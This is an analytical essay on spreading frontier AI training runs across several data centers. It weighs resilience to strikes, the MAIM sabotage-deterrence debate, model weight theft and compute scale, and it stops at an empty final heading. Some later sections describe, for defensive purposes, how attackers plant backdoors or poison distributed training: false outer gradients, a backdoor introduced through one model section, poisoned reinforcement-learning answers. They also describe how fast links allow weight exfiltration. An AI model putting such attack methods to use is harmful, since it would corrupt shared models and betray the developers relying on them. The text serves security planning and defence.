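Sites in real projects will probably differ more in size. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses and to connect several only when they need more than about 10 gigawatts. It expects those sites to range from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts. A project with one 3-gigawatt campus and fourteen 500-megawatt campuses would have 15 sites but an effective number of 8.

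### What attackers have been able to reach

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 are a useful test of dispersal because Amazon had designed the services there to survive the loss of a building. Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three availability zones, which back one another up. According to Fortune (2026), the zones in a region are a meaningful distance apart, but no more than 100 km.

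On March 1, objects struck a data center in one zone of Amazon's United Arab Emirates region and started a fire. eeNews Europe reported that the region's other zones kept running at first, and that Amazon advised customers to switch to them or to another region. But a second zone also went down, and 404 Media counted about 60 Amazon services down in the area. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans, which rely on moving work between zones, failed because two of the three zones were lost.

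One reason such plans fail is a shortage of capacity. An expert quoted by Fortune says that other data centers in a zone can usually take over from a failed one, but that losing several may leave too little capacity for all the work. A training run would cope better with a shortage, because it could continue at a third of the speed with a third of its chips, whereas a bank can't make customers wait three times as long for a payment. The comparison is only suggestive, since the strikes didn't test a training run.

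Amazon also lost a zone in Bahrain. The Stack reports that the site went offline without a direct hit, and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) attributes the damage to a nearby drone strike. Two buildings can therefore be too close together even if no single weapon could hit both.

Amazon said it expected a long recovery because of the physical damage, and Techzine's *Attacks in the Middle East affect AWS infrastructure* adds that water damage was making the work harder. By then, Amazon was advising customers to run their work in other regions. It seems safest to plan as if a site that takes a direct hit is lost for the rest of the run.

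The sites in Bahrain and the Emirates were several hundred kilometers apart, but that distance did not protect them. Distance between sites did not protect Yandex from Ukrainian strikes either. In a campaign of strikes, a site's safety depends on its distance from the attacker, its air defenses and the attacker's supply of weapons. Amazon's customers could recover because the company had other regions outside the war.

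Suppose an attacker can reach all eight sites of a dispersed run and strikes each one once, with an even chance of destroying it. On average, the run loses half its computing power, as would a single-site run struck once at the same odds. But the single-site run has a 50% chance of stopping outright, while the dispersed run has only a 0.4% chance of losing all eight sites. The dispersed run still has a 64% chance of losing at least four sites, which would at least double the remaining training time.

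So against an attacker who can reach every site, dispersal makes a complete stop unlikely but a serious delay more likely than not, though the attacker has to carry out eight strikes. The calculation assumes that each strike succeeds or fails independently. In practice, an attacker who gets through one site's defenses can probably get through similar defenses elsewhere, so the chance of losing all eight is higher than 0.4%.

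### Cables

Epoch AI acknowledges that links between sites are points of failure that a single campus doesn't have. If the sites are connected in a ring, one broken cable does little harm because data can travel the other way. Destroying one site turns the ring into a chain, which can still carry the gradients with slightly more delay.

Losing two sites can be much worse than losing one. Unless the two are neighbors, as in only 23 of the 253 possible pairs in a ring of 23 sites, their loss splits the ring into two groups that can't reach each other. A synchronous run could continue in only one group, which in the worst case would have 11 of the 21 surviving sites, so two strikes would remove about half the run's computing power. The owner can prevent this by adding a few cables across the ring, but they have to be as fast as the ones they replace.

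A low-communication run can also keep training after a cable cut by falling back on ordinary links. Suppose a cut leaves one site with a leased line of 10 gigabits per second, in a run that trains a 100-billion-weight model with 5-second steps. Sending a full gradient over that line takes 160 seconds, so a synchronous run would slow to about 3% of its normal speed. Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit values sends one small fragment every 14 seconds, which the line can carry in just over a second while the chips keep training.

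*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares its method with synchronous training by analogy with the CAP theorem, a result about databases spread over several computers. When the connection between the computers fails, such a database can't both keep every copy of its data identical and answer every request. Similarly, synchronous training has to stop because it requires identical copies of the model, while Decoupled DiLoCo can continue because it allows the copies to differ for a while.

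For a very large model, even the fallback needs a fairly fast link. In Epoch AI's design, DiLoCo would need 600 gigabits per second, which would fill 60 of those leased lines. But one 800-gigabit channel would be enough, and each link in the design has 7,500 of them. A planner could reserve a few channels along a different route.

An owner who prefers synchronous training can still prepare for a cut by planning to switch to DiLoCo partway through the run, as in the 2023 experiment. The engineers would have to find good outer optimizer settings before the war, since a poor choice could harm the run more than waiting a few days would.

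### Power, spare parts and people

Distant sites can lose power together if they share a regional grid. To account for this, a planner can combine the shares of all the sites on each grid and calculate the effective number as if each grid were one site. Eight equal sites split evenly between two grids have an effective number of 2 for blackouts. In Google's four-region test of Decoupled DiLoCo, the effective number of regions was about 3.6 if the eight learners were equally large.

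A planner can repeat this calculation for anything else that several sites share, such as a cable route or a fuel, and the lowest result shows where the plan is weakest. The power plants in Epoch AI's design all burn gas, for instance, so a gas shortage could affect sites on separate grids.

Spreading data centers across a country, or even a continent, offers little protection against a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* includes this possibility in its review of the debate about sabotaging AI projects. The explosion's electromagnetic pulse could damage power grids and electronics over a very wide area and set AI development back by years. Few attackers could do this, and doing it would risk nuclear war.

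The remaining dependencies are easier to overlook because they aren't part of the network. Decoupled DiLoCo's synchronizer needs a standby at another site. Spare chips are no use if the owner stores them all on the campus that is destroyed, and buying more may be impossible in a crisis. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

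A run also depends on a few people who know how to rescue it, as Covenant AI's engineers did when their model stopped improving. If all of them work in one office, that office is essential to the run even though it contains no AI chips. Delaney lists attacks on leading researchers among the actions a hostile state might take. Training a second team in another city costs little compared with the hardware, but it takes longer than buying a standby server.

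### The argument that AI projects should stay vulnerable

Some strategists see the ease of attacking AI projects as a possible source of peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the argument against its critics. It goes roughly like this:

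1. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that overcame even a nuclear deterrent.
2. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to use them, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They would be able to sabotage the project, because frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too large and hot to hide underground easily.
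4. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to race for superintelligence in the first place.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate. MAIM instead relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. The threatened actions escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers and finally to wider hostilities. The paper also recommends building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

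Spreading training across several data centers makes it harder to stop with a physical attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that an attack on AI infrastructure, unlike a nuclear strike, is not guaranteed to succeed, because owners can rebuild data centers, move training elsewhere after an attack, or use decentralized training so that it depends less on particular buildings.

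*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly argues that missiles and drones would have trouble covering enough of the hardware, so sabotage would delay a project without preventing its success. Its author had taken part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and he hadn't yet seen one in which espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is limited. The result of such a game also depends partly on what its designers assume about the damage.

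In the example with eight equal sites, if 50 days of training were left, an attacker who wanted to delay the model by six months would have to destroy seven of them, because two surviving sites would finish only five months late. Destroying fewer might be enough earlier in the run, or if the attacker struck repeatedly. Delaying a country's whole AI industry would take more, since it has other projects.

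Dispersal may weaken the threat of attack even more against what Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter, which they call an intelligence recursion. In it, a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human involvement. Much of that work would consist of running copies of a finished model, which needs far less communication than training. A state could spread the copies over many ordinary data centers, and an attack on one would remove only those running there.

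### Replies to the objection

Hendrycks and Khoja mainly reply that projects are vulnerable now, and that protecting them would take time and effort the owner could otherwise spend on staying ahead. Delaney includes much the same reply in his review, noting that computing power is still very centralized and fairly easy to destroy.

The strength of this reply depends on how much the owner has to give up. If a project already needs several campuses to get enough electricity, spreading the run may reduce training efficiency by 5% or less. Spare sites, extra cable routes and air defenses cost much more, and a project that has to wait years for permits could lose its lead. The reply is therefore a better argument against full protection than against spreading a run over a few sites.

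Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can be useful even if it isn't decisive. Threats could steer a rival away from the riskiest kinds of research, and a rival that has to protect itself has less to spend on AI. If it hardens its project and refuses to negotiate, other states learn that its intentions are hostile and can decide how to respond. An owner who spreads training across several sites only to get enough electricity might accidentally signal hostile intentions too.

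A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article defends the paper in another way. The commenter concedes that a state could weaken MAIM by hardening and dispersing its computing power as much as possible, but suggests that states that value the stability of mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their computing power centralized. They would need a way to detect cheating, and a dispersed run could be hard to distinguish from ordinary cloud computing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that poor visibility is already a bigger problem than the paper acknowledges.

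Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25%. He multiplies a 70% chance that China would expect a superintelligent United States to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then act, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Dispersed training is one of his reasons for doubting that the United States would back down. These are one analyst's estimates, and the chance of the United States backing down should probably be lower if an owner could make a project much harder to stop.

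### Whether dispersal would make a race more dangerous

Defenders of MAIM fear that a state which can't easily sabotage a project will do something more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja write that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting rivals' projects or stealing their models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says that stability depends on both sides being able to see and sabotage each other's projects.

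MIRI's essay describes the same danger in terms of deterrence theory. Deterrence by denial means threatening to make an action fail, while deterrence by punishment means threatening enough harm to outweigh the gains even if the action succeeds. If attackers can't deny a rival its model, they may threaten to punish it by attacking targets unrelated to AI. According to the essay, this is far more likely to escalate.

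But denial also helps the defender. A state that could once have stopped a project with one strike might decide that a delay isn't worth attacking eight sites on a nuclear power's territory. Wildeford and Delaney describe such a strategy for the United States, which would harden its projects, obscure their progress and threaten massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks firm agreements about what would provoke an attack.

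Both sides agree that dispersal makes a limited attack less useful, but they disagree about whether a rival would then hold back or attack on a larger scale. That probably depends on how frightened the rival is. A government that sees a foreign AI project as only a commercial threat has little reason to start a war over it, but one that expects to lose its independence might accept enormous risks. The attacks in the Gulf and Russia don't settle this, because they happened during wars already under way.

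The transition from one site to several could be more dangerous than either a concentrated project or a fully dispersed one. New sites take years to build, and a rival can see many of them going up. If the rival expects to lose the ability to stop the project once the sites are connected, it has a reason to act before then. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that a state could threaten to attack a project that tried to build a large underground data center. A state could make the same threat against a half-finished network of sites.

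## Protecting weights and updates at every site

With DiLoCo, as with ordinary data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model. An attacker would have to destroy many copies to stop the run by force, but a thief needs only one and can choose the site with the weakest protection. A saboteur may also need only one site, because the software merges each learner's updates into every other copy.

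### The odds of losing one copy out of eight

If each of eight sites has a 2% chance per year of a successful theft, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. For the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design, it would be about 37%. To bring the combined risk for eight sites down to 2%, the owner would have to cut the risk at each one to about 0.25%.

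One poorly secured site can undo that work. If seven sites each have a 0.25% risk and the eighth has a 10% risk, the total risk is almost 12%. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) makes the same point about copies in general: thieves can still get the weights if a less secure copy exists somewhere.

Some copies of the weights are easy to forget. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the synchronizer holds the whole model, and each learner copies its weights into CPU memory after every step. Checkpoints that the owner stores in other cities are also copies.

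The assumption of independence is doubtful, because one owner's sites usually run the same software. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it at every site. The WannaCry attack spread this way to 200,000 computers in 150 countries. If a thief who could break into one site could always break into all eight, the total risk would be 2%, the same as for one site.

The risks are probably partly shared between sites and partly local. If half of each site's 2% came from a shared flaw and half from local causes, the chance of at least one theft would be about 9%. The chance of an intruder getting into all eight sites through the shared flaw would be 1%, compared with practically zero if the risks were independent. Shared flaws therefore make theft somewhat less likely than in the simple calculation, but they make sabotage of the whole run much more likely.

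A thief with a limited budget can't put as much effort into attacking each of eight sites as into attacking a single one, but can study all eight, pick the weakest, and try another if that attack fails.

### Whether one large campus would be safer

A single campus with the same number of chips also has many employees, contractors and suppliers. If the risk of theft grows in proportion to the number of people with access, a campus eight times as large has about the same 15% risk as eight small ones, and dispersal doesn't increase the risk.

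However, some of the exposure grows with the number of sites. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force, calls for two fully vetted people to be present in secure areas at all times. Filling one post around the clock takes about four people working 40 hours a week, so two posts take about 8 people at one site and 67 across eight sites. These people may not have permission to read the weights, but they can reach the machines that hold them. Using more sites also adds long cables and more equipment that engineers manage remotely.

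The extra exposure matters less if the owner plans to sell access to the finished model from many data centers, since each will need a copy anyway. It matters more if the owner keeps the model for internal research. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider this second case, particularly a company close to automating its own AI research.

Thieves can also bypass the data centers. According to a FAR.AI talk, *Security*, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a rival can learn some valuable training methods from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An owner with weights on laptops should probably fix that before worrying about the risk of adding another data center.

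### The same security level everywhere

RAND defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should usually stop. The last column of the table below lists some measures that become harder or more expensive with several sites.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Control and log access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems |
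| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Reduce the number of people with access; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limit outgoing data in hardware; use confidential computing; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Store weights on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

A run with seven sites at SL4 and one at SL2 has roughly SL2 protection against theft, so an owner who wants SL4 protection has to pay for it at every site. RAND warns that costs rise steeply with each level, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

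Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with authorized access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. That target will be hard to meet with eight sites if each has its own administrators. One central team could manage them all, but then a password stolen from that team might give access to every site.

### Links fast enough for training are fast enough for theft

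At SL4, hardware limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so copying the model out would take too long to go unnoticed. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work even for ordinary uses of a model, and the limits are especially poorly suited to multi-site training.

In the earlier example, a model with 100 billion weights trains in 5-second steps, and DiLoCo with 4-bit values sends an average of 0.8 gigabits per second from each site. At 16 bits per weight, the whole model is 1,600 gigabits, so a thief who took over that connection could send it out in about 33 minutes. A larger model would take the same time to steal, because training it would require a proportionally faster connection. If the link could carry a full gradient in one step, the theft would take 5 seconds.

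Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by putting all systems with direct access to the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, and forbidding network connections between enclaves. Any transfer above the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that multi-site training "may prove infeasible" under these restrictions, and speculate that sites could instead exchange gradients by courier once a day during reinforcement learning.

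For pretraining, the long interval between exchanges would be a bigger obstacle than the amount of data. A 4-bit update for a model the size of Llama 3 is about 200 gigabytes, which fits on one drive. But with 5-second steps, a daily exchange means H = 17,280, while the DiLoCo experiments described earlier stopped at about 2,000. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether better-protected network links could replace the drives. Until someone answers that question, an owner who wants SL5 security probably can't count on a networked multi-site run.

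### Encrypting the links and the chips

Encrypted links are an obvious minimum below SL5. Without encryption, someone tapping a cable carrying Decoupled DiLoCo traffic could collect the whole model in 24 steps, because the learners and the synchronizer exchange pieces of the weights. Original DiLoCo sends only updates, but a thief with an old copy of the model could use them to bring it up to date. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) uses updates in the same way to let participants who fall behind catch up.

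For connections between facilities, Thiergart and colleagues call for two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Epoch AI's design has 23 links with 7,500 channels each. If each device handled one channel, the network would need 690,000 devices, counting two at each end of every channel. With DiLoCo, one channel per link would be enough, and the network would need 92 devices. Low-communication training can therefore make the links much cheaper to protect.

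Encrypting traffic between sites doesn't stop an intruder inside a site, or prevent a healthy learner from sending its weights to an impostor. That transfer is a risk in Decoupled DiLoCo because a returning learner receives a complete copy of the weights from another learner. The chips at each end should prove their identity and show which software they are running before they exchange anything.

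Confidential computing provides that proof, and keeps the weights encrypted except while they are in use inside the chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, but in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for production. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's ordinary processor to isolate memory and verify code, and manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim to stop. That exclusion is more worrying when intruders have eight buildings to choose from. Hardware changes take years, so an owner has to ask manufacturers for them long before the training run.

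### Splitting the model between sites

If no site holds the whole model, a thief has to break into more than one. Suppose the owner puts half the layers at four sites and the other half at four others. With the same independent 2% risk at each site, the chance of losing both halves in a year is 0.6%, compared with 15% if all eight sites held full copies. A security flaw shared across sites would remove much of that benefit.

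Like any pipeline between sites, the split makes the run easier to stop, and it also increases communication. Each site needs a partner that holds the other half of the model, and for Llama 3 each pair would exchange about 67 billion activation values in each direction at every step. With DiLoCo and H = 100, a site sends 405 billion values once every 100 steps, or about 4 billion per step. At the same precision, the split needs about 17 times as much traffic, plus some more to merge the copies of each half.

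Compression like Pluralis's can greatly shrink activations, but the chips still depend on the long-distance link during every step. Kryś and colleagues list as an open question whether models split this way can achieve savings like DiLoCo's.

Splitting the model also doesn't prevent sabotage. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes an attacker who controls one middle section of a model and sees neither the original text nor the output. The attacker trains a separate model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret phrase triggers, and then gradually introduces that behavior into the shared model through the section they control.

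### How one learner can corrupt the rest

In DiLoCo, a compromised learner can do harm by sending a false outer gradient. Suppose seven learners send 0.10 for one weight and the eighth sends −10. The average is −1.16, so the outer step moves the weight far in the wrong direction at every site.

A norm check measures the overall size of an update, in practice its length as a vector. If the software shrinks the false value to the median size, 0.10, the average in the example becomes 0.075, and the next merge is only slightly worse than it should be. *Covenant-72B* describes scaling updates relative to the median in this way.

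*EDiT* (2024), a method related to DiLoCo, tracks the usual size of updates during training and removes any that are abnormally large. This check was meant to prevent instability rather than attacks. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) includes EDiT in the training strategy for a model with 300 billion weights, so such checks seem practical at a fairly large scale.

Robust averaging limits the influence of extreme values without having to decide who sent them. For example, the software can take the median for each weight, or drop the highest and lowest values before averaging. Both give 0.10 in the example. Older methods with strong guarantees were too slow for large networks, but *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) reports a faster one that blocked many known attacks with little loss of accuracy when there was no attack. ("Byzantine" is the researchers' term for participants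 that may send anything at all.)

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) explains that no averaging rule can generally work once half or more of the participants are hostile. Using two learners gives the smallest compute penalty, but if one is compromised, the software can't determine from the two updates which to trust. With eight learners, robust averaging can in principle tolerate three hostile ones.

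These checks are still needed with Decoupled DiLoCo's merging rule. The rule averages the lengths and directions of updates separately, so a very long update can't dominate the direction. But if one of eight equally weighted learners sends an update 1,000 times the normal length, the merged step is still about 126 times too long. A learner can also gain too much influence by reporting a false token count. Under the synchronizer's weighting formula, a learner that exaggerates its tokens tenfold gets 100 times its proper weight, or about 93% of the total among eight otherwise equal learners. An owner can prevent this fairly easily by rejecting token counts that a site's chips couldn't have produced.

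A saboteur who sends updates of normal size is harder to catch. Honest updates already point in almost unrelated directions, so checking for an unusual direction does little to identify a malicious one.

### What attack tests have found

Catching most of the bad updates may not be enough. In *Your Neighbors Know* (2026), one attacker planted a backdoor in a network whose members average their models with one another. Averaged across the honest members' models, the backdoor still worked 55% of the time when half of the attacker's updates were rejected, and 34% of the time when three-quarters were. It remained for many rounds after the attacker stopped, so an owner who discovers tampering should probably go back to a clean checkpoint rather than wait for honest training to undo the damage.

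*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) found that a single participant could make other participants' models refuse any prompt containing a secret trigger, even though those participants had never trained on a poisoned example. The paper proposes a filter that each participant applies to incoming updates before averaging them.

Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness, although its participants can share text instead of weights. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) attacked this kind of training with poisoned answers to mathematics and coding problems. Some attacks succeeded every time after as few as 50 rounds of training. Their defenses either check how likely the model was to write an answer or ask another model to judge it. These defenses stopped every attack except one that made answers correct but needlessly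 long.

None of these three experiments used DiLoCo's outer step, so their success rates may not apply to a multi-site pretraining run. Lidin and colleagues provide somewhat closer evidence from a public run that trained a 1.2-billion-weight model using compressed updates from strangers. They rescaled every update vector to the same length before averaging, and report that this greatly reduced the effect of faulty or hostile participants. In simulations with only honest participants, the rescaling didn't slow training.

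Lidin and colleagues also scored updates with the same before-and-after loss test as Covenant AI, but their validators could test only five participants per round. An owner with eight learners could test all of them at every merge. Even so, Lidin and colleagues warn that some malicious behavior may escape detection.

### Replaying a site's work

An owner has a stronger check than a volunteer network does, because it can repeat a learner's work on identical chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a log of which learners joined each merge, how many tokens they processed and when each update arrived. Engineers can use this log to replay a run and get weights that are identical to the last bit. Google built the feature for debugging and testing failures, but an owner could also use it to look for tampering. A trusted team would start from a saved state, repeat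 some of a site's steps on the same text, and compare the result with what the site sent.

Repeating 1% of the work adds about 1% to the computation. If the team chooses the rounds to repeat at random, it has a 1% chance of catching a learner that cheats in one round, a 63% chance if the learner cheats in 100 rounds, and a 95% chance if it cheats in 300. The log and saved states must be stored where the site's own staff can't alter them.

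Replay can't reveal that the original instructions were harmful. If the training text was already poisoned, or every site runs the same corrupted program, an accurate replay reproduces the damage.

### Software and credentials that every site shares

Robust averaging assumes that most learners are honest, but a shared flaw can compromise them all at once. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) notes that attackers may compromise machines before installation, through malicious firmware or a supplier's code. If eight sites buy the same chips and install the same software update, they may all have the same backdoor. Their model updates would then agree, so none would look like an outlier.

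An intruder could also bypass the averaging through the control system. Decoupled DiLoCo keeps one learner's hardware failures from stopping the others, but an intruder who controls Pathways, the system that coordinates the learners, might be able to stop them all. An intruder in the synchronizer could change the merged weights directly, after any checks on the learners' updates.

Using different suppliers reduces the chance that one flaw affects everything. But the federal security guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on warns that variety adds complexity and can lead to mistakes. Different training software at each site would also make exact replay harder. An owner may do better to use the same software at every site but install each update at one site first, require two people to approve changes, and give each site its own passwords and encryption keys.

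A planner can look for remaining single points of failure by listing every administrator account and every key that approves software, along with the sites each could shut down or alter. An account is a single point of failure if its stolen password could stop all eight sites.

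## Checking whether the project keeps its advantage in scale

A dispersed project also needs enough computing power to compete, because larger training runs generally produce better models. A developer has a scale advantage if it can put more computation into one run than its rivals can. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper, finds that the computation used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger clusters. A dispersed project needs extra chips to make up for the losses that come with distance, which a rival with one big campus avoids.

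### The break-even

The comparison should be between the effective compute that each project can put into a single run. If both have the same goodput, and only the dispersed project waits for distant sites, the two are equal when:

dispersed project's compute = rival's compute × compute penalty / share of time not waiting

With a compute penalty of 1.5 and no waiting, the dispersed project needs 1.5 times its rival's compute.

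| How the sites train | Compute needed (rival = 1) | Size of each of eight equal sites | Delay if the project has only as much compute as its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, 5% longer | 1.05 | 13% of the rival's campus | About 2 weeks |
| Low-communication, penalty of 1.2 | 1.2 | 15% | 1.5 months |
| Low-communication, penalty of 1.5 | 1.5 | 19% | 3.5 months |

The last column shows how long leading training runs take to grow by the same factor, at a rate of 4.1-fold a year. A project with a penalty of 1.5 and no extra chips would therefore train models at the scale its rival reached three or four months earlier. Whether this lag matters depends on how close the race is.

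Counting the chips a company owns would greatly overstate the computing power it can use in one training run. Analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic as a number of NVIDIA H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns about 5 million. Its AI lab, Google DeepMind, used only about 1.6 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google rents out many of the others or uses them for products such as search and advertising.

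A lab doesn't devote all its compute to training either. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and Epoch AI's earlier work suggests most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of the total. A planner should count only the chips the owner can commit for the whole run.

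### How much one site holds

In December 2025 Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world. The largest data centers had about 300,000 each, less than 2% of the total. Both figures are now out of date. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In March 2026, when most of those chips were probably running, the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 690,000, or 3.4% of the 20.2 million.

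Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, to reach 1.1 million in July. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch's *Data Insights*. If the total in operation grew at that rate too, it was about 25 million in July and 37 million in November. Colossus 2's 1.1 million would be about 4% of the July total and 3% of the November total.

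The order changes if sites are ranked by electrical power. Epoch AI's September ranking put Colossus 2 first at about 946 megawatts, but the November update of its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle ahead at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 apparently still has more computing power, because its chips do more arithmetic per watt. These figures are estimates, and Epoch expects about one in five of its power figures to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

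A site's share of the world's compute is a poor measure of how much one project depends on it. The table compares each developer's total compute in December 2025 with the compute at its largest site in Epoch AI's June dataset. Some sites had other users, so the shares are upper limits.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Largest site | Capacity | Share of the developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
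| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | New Albany, Ohio | 210,000 | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | New Carlisle, Indiana | 470,000 | 39% |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | Temple, Texas | 170,000 | 17% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, Memphis | 280,000 each | 46% each |

These shares are rough. Anthropic's could be anywhere from 27% to 56% because its total is uncertain. The shares can also change quickly. By mid-January, Meta's Prometheus cluster had 410,000 H100-equivalents, about 41% of Meta's December total. SpaceXAI was the most concentrated of the five, with about 91% of its compute at two sites in the same metropolitan area.

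### Linking medium-sized sites

Google has many medium-sized data centers but none as large as Colossus 2, so it would have to link several to match that site. By Epoch AI's estimates and projections for August 2026, Google's eight largest had about 1.57 million H100-equivalents in total. They ranged from 130,000 in Lincoln, Nebraska, to 310,000 in Pryor, Oklahoma. Microsoft's two Fairwater locations had about 1.19 million together. The table assumes each owner uses every chip for one run.

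| Sites | H100-equivalents | Effective, synchronous with 5% waiting | Effective, with a penalty of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 alone | 1.10 million | 1.10 million (no waiting) | 1.10 million (no penalty) |
| Microsoft's two Fairwater locations | 1.19 million | 1.13 million | 0.79 million |
| Google's eight largest | 1.57 million | 1.49 million | 1.05 million |

Connected by fast fiber, Google's eight sites would have about a third more effective compute than Colossus 2. With a penalty of 1.5, they would have slightly less. The two would be equal at a penalty of 1.43, which is within the range of 1 to 1.5 that a planner should allow for with eight learners. Google could improve its chance of staying ahead by grouping the sites into fewer learners or by adding more sites.

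Microsoft has less room for losses, because its two locations break even at a penalty of 1.08. However, two learners had almost no penalty in Google's tests.

These comparisons are hypothetical. Each site's capacity estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5, and both owners need many of these chips for other work. SpaceXAI couldn't use all of Colossus 2 for one run either, because it shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

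### How dispersal can add scale

An owner that can't get enough power in one place may be able to get it in several. Epoch AI cites a 2025 finding by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if they cut their power use for about 22 hours a year, when demand peaks. That would be enough to run and cool roughly 60 sites the size of New Carlisle.

Those 22 hours are only 0.25% of a year, but a synchronous run is as slow as its slowest site. If 23 sites cut back at different times, at least one would run slowly for up to 506 hours, almost 6% of the year. The owner could avoid most of this loss by temporarily dropping the affected site or using decoupled learners. Sites on the same grid would probably cut back together, which would waste fewer hours but slow more sites at once.

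Utilities may also prefer smaller contracts. Before a utility builds transmission lines for a huge campus, it has to consider that demand for AI might fall or the customer might go bankrupt. A utility can replace a 400-megawatt customer more easily than one that uses several gigawatts.

The grid becomes an obstacle at the largest sizes. The highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, so few places could power a 10-gigawatt campus from the grid without major new lines. A load that large could also destabilize the grid, particularly if it fluctuates as users come and go.

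A dispersed project can keep growing after its original sites are full, because it can link another data center wherever power becomes available. A single campus eventually runs out of land or grid capacity. But the dispersed project's compute penalty may rise with each added learner.

### Why companies still prefer large campuses

Epoch AI points out that saving checkpoints, scheduling work and synchronizing chips are harder across several sites. Each site also has its own permits and regulations, and needs enough skilled workers and materials. If an owner builds at eight sites, local problems could delay any of them, though a delay at one needn't hold up the other seven.

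The campus also gives researchers more freedom. Any training method designed for distant sites will also work on a campus, but a method that needs constant communication may be impractical across hundreds of kilometers. An owner that spreads training across distant sites is therefore betting on how people will train models several years from now. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning and synthetic data currently favor dispersed sites, but a new method could reverse this.

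A planner can't quantify that risk precisely, and neither 1.05 nor 1.5 includes it. An owner can limit the risk by making at least one site large enough to train a competitive model on its own, though that site would be a better target.

The choice is different for an owner that can't get a larger campus for several years. Linking eight 300-megawatt sites gives more than five times the effective compute of training on one such site, even with a penalty of 1.5, so the owner would accept a lot of inconvenience to do it.

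### What companies are building

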